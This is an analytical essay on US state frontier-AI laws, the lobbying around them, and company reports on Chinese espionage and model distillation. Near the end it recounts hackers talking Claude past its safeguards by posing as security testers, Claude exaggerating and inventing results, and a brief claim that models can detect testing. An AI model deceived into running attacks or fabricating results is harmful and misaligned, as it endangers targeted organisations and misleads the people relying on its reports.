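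Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This is nearly true, since Kwon objected to the state's role and hardly discussed the bill's duties. Kwon's point about expertise was reasonable, but his warning about relocation was weaker because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company was based. A company could have avoided the law by withholding its models from California, but would have lost a large market.

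Kwon also pointed to existing federal efforts, including the voluntary White House commitments and Biden's short-lived executive order. OpenAI had backed a bill to establish the federal AI Safety Institute in law, but the institute could not compel developers to do anything.

Google and Meta feared that the bill would hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta had a particular reason for concern because the bill required developers to consider how other people might modify their models, which is much harder for a company that publishes the weights. But the final text limited the shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled, so Meta would not have needed a way to shut down other people's copies.

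The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in a competitive industry. Few start-ups could spend $100 million training a model, but investors hope that some will grow large enough to do so. Many start-ups also build their products on open-weight models from bigger companies.

Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved it but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

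### The case for the bill

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, cautiously supported the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it. The employees' support suggests that some people with inside knowledge disagreed with their employers. The signatories were self-selected, however, and did not necessarily represent their colleagues.

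The Assembly's privacy committee argued that the duties were "not onerous" because they broadly matched procedures the companies already claimed to follow. It also noted that the bill did not create a licensing system. OpenAI was therefore opposing milder rules than the licensing Altman had requested in 2023, though he had wanted federal licensing, and only for more capable models.

### Why most large developers opposed it

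OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which seems odd if safety rules protect large developers from competition. One explanation, consistent with Salop and Scheffman's model, is that the bill exempted small competitors, so the largest developers would have paid for compliance and gained little protection. The bill also included a plan for a public computing cluster to help researchers and start-ups, which companies trying to keep out newcomers would have had no reason to want.

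Critics who suspect capture can reply that companies still choose whether to favour state or federal regulation. A company risks little by supporting federal rules while Congress is not passing any, and a weak federal law might later displace stronger state ones. On this view, OpenAI could have asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024 for the same selfish reason. But if both support and opposition count as evidence of capture, no behaviour could count against the charge. Kwon's letter fits the critics' explanation and a sincere belief that national security is a federal matter equally well.

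The theory might explain Anthropic's position better. Anthropic competed mainly with other large developers and already had a framework, so it could have benefited from a law that made Meta and xAI catch up. But OpenAI and Google also had frameworks and opposed the bill, while Musk supported it before xAI had published one. Anthropic had also asked the legislature not to prescribe what a protocol must contain. A company trying to burden its rivals would more likely have wanted the law to require its own practices.

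Zeff's headline reflects the opposite criticism, that Anthropic weakened the bill. The best argument for this view is that punishment after a catastrophe comes too late. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million in damage that the bill treated as catastrophic. Victims could have sought much more in damages, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible harm grows.

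Anthropic's defenders can argue that a rigid rule based on immature science might have made companies spend time on the wrong precautions. The amended bill was also still more than a paperwork law, because it kept the duty of care, the audits and the power to seek court orders. But the amendments removed most of the state's power to punish carelessness before it hurt someone, and the critics are right that this was a substantial loss.

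The amendments had limited success if they were meant to make the bill easier to pass. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. It approved the final version by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Anthropic moved from opposition to qualified approval, but OpenAI and the bill's critics in Congress remained opposed.

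### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, because it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

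The point about specialised models had some merit, because SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order, though Newsom could have asked for one. His complaint about basic functions was less convincing, because the same model can both answer a customer's question and help plan a cyberattack.

His reasons only partly matched the companies' arguments.

| Argument | Who made it to California's lawmakers | Newsom's position |
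|---|---|---|
| National security rules belong to the federal government | OpenAI | Rejected: a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| The bill threatens innovation | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and others | Largely agreed |
| Rules must adapt because the science is young | Anthropic | Agreed, but drew the opposite conclusion about signing |
| The bill should exempt smaller developers | Anthropic welcomed this | Criticised the focus on large models |

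Newsom's emphasis on how people use AI resembles the position that IBM took before the US Senate in 2023. As with Anthropic's letter and the amendments, the resemblance does not show that IBM or anyone else persuaded him. He had voiced his worry about innovation earlier in September, when he said at a conference held by the software company Salesforce that the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", TheWrap reported.

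In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, refused to believe that Newsom really thought it covered too little, and noted that the governor had faced heavy lobbying. His suspicion is understandable, because a law that also covered small models would have drawn even more industry opposition. But Newsom's private motives are unknown, and he did explicitly reject OpenAI's main argument.

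After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose advice informed Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt. In August 2024, however, Amodei had described the protocols in the amended SB 1047 as flexible and told Newsom that companies could decide the details.

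## California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked three experts how California should govern the most capable models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

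### Developers' test results in the California report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argued that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. Much of that evidence came from the developers' own documents.

| Company document, 2025 | What the California report took from it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | "Medium" risk for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous action |
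| OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, April | The models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | The next model would quite probably need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, May | The company had added those safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them |
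| Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | A version released within months might cut the resources needed for a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more |

Most of these entries are forecasts or precautions based on the companies' own thresholds, not measurements of harm. The California report also cited a test by outside researchers in which OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of expert virologists. That result did not rely on OpenAI's own claims, but the test measured knowledge, and the later Active Site trial showed that there can be a large gap between knowledge and success in a laboratory.

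Bommasani and colleagues called current testing methods "nascent and ad hoc" and warned that models can often detect testing, so the results might understate the danger. They described the evidence for risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. They also cited tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose internal documents described the risks of climate change. They did not accuse AI developers of the same conduct, but recommended "trust but verify", with published information, outside evaluation, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

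Using developers' warnings to justify a law that mainly requires developers to provide more information is somewhat circular. This does little harm here, because the argument for disclosure does not depend on the warnings being true. If the companies had exaggerated, better disclosure would help to expose it. The same warnings would have been a much weaker basis for licensing, which would have restricted developers before anyone had checked the claims.

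The California report took no position on any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener soon cited it when he announced new provisions for SB 53 in July. He quoted its sentence about "concerning capability jumps" in companies' own reporting, inserting the names of OpenAI and Anthropic. Until then, the bill had dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate had passed that version in May by 37 votes to 0.

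### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can pass the threshold by improving an older model. To count as a "large" frontier developer, a company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. In autumn 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* counted five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

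Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
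- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, as well as lawful activity by the federal government.

| Duty | Who must comply | What leading developers already did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights | Large developers | Most had published one |
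| Follow the framework, review it every year, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Large developers | They had promised to follow their frameworks, but SB 53 attached a penalty |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | System cards, which the law accepts |
| Summarise the model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part played by outside evaluators | Large developers | Often in system cards, but not consistently |
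| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from using models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large developers | New |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | New in the United States, though signatories of the EU Code had accepted similar duties |
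| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | New as a specific duty |
| Do not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law | All frontier developers, with an anonymous internal channel at large ones | New protection for reports of dangers that break no other law |

The sponsors of SB 53 told legislators that the bill's duties on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). One sponsor, Encode AI, said the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

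The frameworks do not have to meet any particular standard, so a developer could comply by faithfully following a poor one. SB 53 does not require a developer to run any specific test or withhold a dangerous model. Its main innovation is to let the state punish a company for breaking its published promises or misleading the public about them.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company is at least fifteen times as large. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing this fine.

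SB 53 fines developers for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and failing to follow their own frameworks, but not for causing disasters. San Francisco Public Press's calculation that a $1 million fine for a disaster with 50 victims comes to $20,000 a life is therefore a little misleading. Victims would have to sue under other laws. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published frameworks might help them by showing a court what careful companies in the industry do.

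### What the legislature dropped, and who asked

SB 53 was strictest in the summer of 2025. On 16 July an Assembly committee added yearly audits, in which outsiders would check whether each large developer was following its own protocol. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the committee followed the working group's advice on outside assessment and set the start date at 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The committee added the audits despite renewed objections from technology companies, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The sponsors backed the audits in a letter that Encode AI (2025) published in August.

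Amendments on 5 September removed the audits and much else.

| Subject | Summer 2025 drafts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Report any unauthorised access | Report only if it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Publish them | Send confidential summaries to the state |
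| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | The Attorney General could do it by regulation | A state department recommends changes and the legislature decides |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law broader. The change on stolen weights is hard to defend, because a thief can train the safeguards out of a model and use it months later. A report within 15 days is of little use once someone has been injured. The New York bill of that year required a report whenever a theft demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm.

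A second analysis by legislative staff, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September, describes all the changes, including the one on audits, as a response to "opposition concerns". It lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

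Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for removing the audits. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in discussions, that Anthropic had provided technical assistance, and that Wiener had talked to TechNet. Wiener said in September that he could not recall many of the details, and his office would not say who had been involved in individual edits. In November he still could not recall key details of the whistleblower changes, according to the outlet's article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

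Nathan Calvin of Encode says in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that OpenAI worked consistently to weaken SB 53. He campaigned for the bill and OpenAI subpoenaed him over that work, so he is well informed but not neutral. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told Politico that the company had been particularly successful in shaping the laws in California and New York through their governors. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that no single stakeholder had engineered his decisions. These statements make it very likely that industry pressure weakened the bill and fairly likely that OpenAI contributed, but they do not connect any company to the removal of the audits.

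### Anthropic's endorsement and OpenAI's letter

Anthropic was the only large developer to support SB 53 publicly before it passed. Its letter appears in the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Legislature, 2025), and describes the bill after the September amendments, so Anthropic endorsed the version without audits.

The company would have preferred a federal law, but argued that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one. It acknowledged that SB 53 would formalise what it and several competitors were already doing, but argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. This is a reasonable argument for a legal minimum, though it also suits a company that already meets it.

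SB 53 does little to stop developers from weakening their frameworks, since it allows such changes as long as the developer publishes them and gives reasons. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

On 11 August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code, or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it already worked with CAISI.

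Lehane argued that federal bodies, unlike states, can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also argued that inconsistent standards would burden American companies, while Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws. He wanted California to exempt start-ups from duties that large companies could meet more easily. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) described the letter as a turnaround, because OpenAI had long wanted federal rules that would override state laws.

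OpenAI's proposal required very little equivalence, though accepting equivalent rules is a sensible way to avoid duplicate paperwork. Agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and under Lehane's wording a developer would meet California's requirements by signing one, regardless of later test results. The EU Code requires developers to have a framework but not to publish it in full, so Californians could have lost access to the document that SB 53 was meant to make public. Transformer reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the company's professed interest in harmonised rules "very disingenuous" and suspected that it simply wanted fewer bills.

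Under the final version of SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates California law. The law offers no such option for the framework or the transparency report, and the EU Code does not qualify as a substitute.

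By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) was listing SB 53 among the state laws it supported, and in August it called on California to strengthen the law. The company had not needed to change much to comply, which may explain why it dropped its opposition so quickly.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because many of them are its customers.

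Amodei's reply is nearly right, though a start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold would still have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Few start-ups can afford to train such a model, and those that build products on other companies' models have no obligations under the law. Sacks's charge therefore doesn't describe SB 53 accurately.

It also gives Anthropic too much credit for state legislation. Wiener introduced SB 1047 before Anthropic took any public position on it, and the company at first offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Anthropic helped with the drafting and gave the bill credibility by endorsing it, but other people started the campaign.

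A narrower charge is that SB 53 raised costs for Anthropic's large rivals. Meta and xAI probably had more new work to do than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But these companies spend billions of dollars on AI, so the cost of writing a framework and reporting incidents could hardly change their prices or the models they train.

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 wanted it to cover more small companies. In the floor analysis, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to the revenue threshold and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited revenue and powerful models. Their objection had merit on safety grounds. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size because small developers can build risky models. But extending the law would also have imposed costs on the smallest competitors of the groups'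 members, while Anthropic praised the exemption. If attempts to burden small rivals are a sign of regulatory capture, there is more of it in the opposition to SB 53 than in the support for it. The groups may also have expected a broader bill to attract more opponents.

### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that at that level OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model hiding its aims or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so this would be a violation.

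OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

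The dispute shows that SB 53 can work without inside information, because the Midas Project could compare two documents that OpenAI had published. But the argument quickly turned to what OpenAI had meant by its wording. A company has an advantage in such an argument because it wrote the text, knows the unpublished test results and can clarify the wording before the next release. An independent auditor could have asked for those results, but the Midas Project could only complain. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek the penalty, and $1 million would not change the release plans of a company of OpenAI's size.

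### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes the legislature agrees to make to a bill as the governor signs it. Hochul used them to bring the Act close to California's law.

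| Subject | RAISE Act as first passed | After Hochul's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California |
| Dangerous models | No release if a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
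| State oversight | Access for officials to most redacted parts of safety plans | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The most important loss was the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because without it New York no longer regulates how safe a model has to be. The Act is still somewhat stronger than SB 53 because it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat offenders, and the new office can build expertise in frontier AI. The law takes effect in January 2027.

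The December 2025 amendments to the New York bill showed that San Francisco Public Press had been too hopeful in September, when it suggested the bill might have withstood lobbying better than California's. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the Act largely by pressing Hochul to copy California's law. Her office did not answer Politico's questions, but Lehane's comment about governors supports at least part of Calvin's account.

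Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, imposes duties similar to California's and also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Audits were the main safeguard that California had dropped, and its drafts would have required them from 2030.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill while the legislature was still considering it. This surprised Calvin, who had expected the company to ask for a bill like the California and New York laws, without audits. He thought OpenAI might have deliberately changed its tactics after realising that they weren't working. The endorsement doesn't fit the idea that OpenAI opposes every substantive rule. The company may have changed its view of audits, wanted to repair its reputation, or calculated that Illinois would require audits anyway. An audit of whether a developer follows its own framework is also easier to accept than a rule about how safe its models must be.

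### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". Congress normally sets a national standard and the states fit their own laws around it. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI wants a few large states to pass laws so similar that they amount to a national standard, which Congress can later adopt. Lehane told Politico that he took the idea from the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates mostly considered those laws too favorable to the industry, particularly because people could not sue companies that broke them.

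He said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI in any case, so the question for OpenAI was "what kind" of rules they would adopt. In Politico's assessment, the laws gave OpenAI a stable legal framework with little regulatory force and little new liability.

In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California had written the core disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added independent verification. He wanted other states to keep to the same elements and warned against "policy creep". He thought states should leave highly technical reviews and the management of major national security risks to the federal government.

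Uniform laws let a developer write one framework for the whole country, and a small state can adopt a tested law without hiring specialists. But in practice the strategy also limits how strict state laws are. To align with California, New York removed its ban on unreasonably dangerous models and cut the highest fine by 90%. Illinois showed that a state can also add to the common standard, but OpenAI supported that addition, and nobody yet knows whether a state could raise the standard over the company's objections.

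OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 supports pre-emption of state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Little would be lost if the federal rules were strong, but if they copied the states' disclosure duties and barred anything stricter, no state could require more than the laws OpenAI had helped to shape.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah, a Republican state, tried to pass a similar law and failed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the state House who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. The bill had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and put the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Whistleblowers could have sued, as they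 can in California. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have required large developers whose chatbots had a million monthly users to have a child protection plan if minors could foreseeably use them.

Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

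The Utah bill's duties on catastrophic risk were about as demanding as those that California had passed and OpenAI would soon praise, so strictness alone does not explain why it failed. The White House had more influence over Republican legislators in Utah than over Democrats in Sacramento or Albany. A federal administration that disliked state regulation in principle could stop a bill close to one that leading AI companies could accept. This is also a weakness in Lehane's strategy, because three Democratic states can hardly set a national standard if the White House discourages Republican states from joining them.

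### Money in elections

Two super PACs that oppose strict AI laws appeared in August 2025, while the California legislature was considering SB 53. Meta set up one for California, and Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded the other, Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. By spring 2026, according to Politico, groups backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

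Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had been the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. The group's network spent well over $1 million against him in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Brockman's contribution was not a decision by OpenAI, but that month the company's policy agenda supported the RAISE Act, while its president's money had paid for a campaign against its lead sponsor. The two can be reconciled if the group was targeting the stronger bill that Bores had originally passed and might pursue in Washington.

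Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A related super PAC spent about $450,000 supporting Bores. Critics of regulatory capture can fairly object to spending by either side. A developer that helps elect the people who regulate it gains influence whether it wants strict rules or weak ones, and legislators who depend on its money may hesitate to require more of it than it has offered to do.

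Heavy spending against one sponsor may be meant to discourage others. A state legislator considering a frontier AI bill now has to weigh the risk that they could face a million-dollar campaign at the next election, and voting records don't show the bills that are never introduced as a result. The threat has not deterred everyone. Fiefia challenged Dan McCay, a sitting Republican state senator, and won the primary on 23 June by 69.5% to 30.5%, four months after the White House had helped to kill his bill.

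## Reports on Chinese espionage and model copying

The test results behind California's SB 53 described dangers in the developers' own models, so the rules based on them applied first to those developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the US government evidence about China. This evidence mainly supports restrictions on other companies, especially Chinese laboratories, which could lose access to advanced chips, and Nvidia, which sells them.

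### OpenAI's submission on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched several American ones. In its 13 March submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data. It also considered DeepSeek's models more likely to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.

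Outsiders could check the last claim most easily, because anyone can download and test R1. OpenAI linked to an evaluation by the networking company Cisco, and CAISI later found that DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests much more often than American ones when testers used a common jailbreak. OpenAI gave no source for calling DeepSeek state-controlled. OpenAI's privacy warning made sense for DeepSeek's own service, but a business that runs the open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China. Wiggers (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* that it was unclear whether OpenAI meant the service or the model.

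OpenAI asked for a narrower ban than that headline suggests. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. OpenAI suggested that security rules for data centres in the top tier could ban Chinese equipment, along with Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". If officials had applied such a ban to open-weight models, cloud companies in allied countries could not have offered R1 to OpenAI's customers. OpenAI also wanted governments to coordinate global bans on Huawei's AI chips.

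*OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) describes how OpenAI also used China to argue for lighter rules on itself. The company asked for continued freedom to train on copyrighted works, and for relief from state laws like SB 1047 in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. It argued that Chinese developers would ignore such restrictions. That may be true, but OpenAI was using DeepSeek to argue both for restricting a competitor and against restricting itself.

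### The espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, described a campaign that the company had detected in September and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention.

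Parts of this account embarrassed Anthropic. The hackers had persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests, and the company's safeguards did not catch them immediately. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work. But Anthropic advised security teams to experiment with AI for defence and mentioned that its investigators had used Claude extensively, which was good publicity for the product.

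Anthropic did not name any victims or explain how it knew that the group was Chinese or worked for a state. It also left out technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, which security companies often publish so that others can search their own networks for the same intruders. Security researchers complained that without these indicators, they could neither confirm the campaign nor use the report to protect anyone.

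The figure of 80–90% is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of activity. By that measure, almost any automated attack would look autonomous, because a person may spend ten minutes deciding whether to proceed and then send one message, while the software sends thousands.

Anthropic's position on the missing details was that it had notified the authorities and industry partners, and had shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Sharing details privately is a reasonable way to protect victims and avoid teaching hackers how to escape detection. Officials may therefore have seen much better evidence than the public, but none published an assessment of it alongside the report.

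Yann LeCun, who had accused Amodei in 2023 of seeking regulatory capture, repeated the charge when Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

The report is an odd way to pursue that purpose. Anthropic did not ask for any law in it, only for more investment in safeguards, better detection and more sharing of threat information. The attackers had also used a closed American model, so the most obvious lesson was that companies like Anthropic should watch their customers more closely. LeCun's suspicion makes more sense as a prediction about how legislators would read the report. A senator might conclude that open models are the greater danger because their developers have no accounts to ban, whereas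 Anthropic could ban the attackers' accounts.

Later that month the House Homeland Security Committee invited Amodei to testify. The invitation, based on an account that nobody outside the company had publicly confirmed, gave Anthropic a platform in Congress, but it also gave legislators a chance to ask for the missing evidence.

### Copying by distillation

In February 2026 both companies accused Chinese competitors of distillation. A developer that distils a model sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities without paying for the research behind them, and then undercut the original on price. The copy may also acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

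OpenAI made its accusations in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February. It said DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and had found "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026). These methods included unauthorised resellers and services that disguised where requests came from, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI also suspected several other Chinese developers and some university laboratories. It recommended that the government work with industry on standards for defending models.

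Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of the total | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Data attached to requests, which led to particular researchers |
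| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Almost four fifths | Similar data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic had "high confidence" in these identifications, and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing this to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it published only a description of the evidence and one approximate example of a prompt. It kept the logs and account records, so outsiders could check little beyond whether MiniMax's product launches fitted the dates.

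The number of exchanges is not enough to establish what the laboratories were doing. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. A hundred programmers who each sent Claude 70 requests a day would pass 150,000 in about a month, so the accusation against DeepSeek, the best known of the three, depends on the content of its requests. Anthropic described them as repetitive and well suited to training, such as requests to grade answers or to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. If that description is right, ordinary programming is unlikely to explain them.

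OpenAI's complaint is also in tension with its request to keep training on other people's copyrighted work. In both cases, a company wanted to train on material whose owner objected. One difference is that the Chinese laboratories had allegedly used false accounts to get around a ban.

Anthropic used its findings to defend chip export controls. Some people had concluded from China's rapid progress that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that this progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that large-scale copying required advanced chips.

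It did not show how large that part was. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, strongly favoured action against copying, but he told Congress in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) that copying's contribution to Chinese AI was hard to estimate. He argued that copying would explain why Chinese models had stayed about seven months behind American ones. The gap would also stay the same if the two countries' industries improved at the same rate.

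The argument about chips is weaker still, at least for simple copying. Claude's answers come from computers that serve Anthropic, so the copier needs chips only for its own training. A common estimate of the operations needed is:

operations ≈ 6 × model parameters × training tokens

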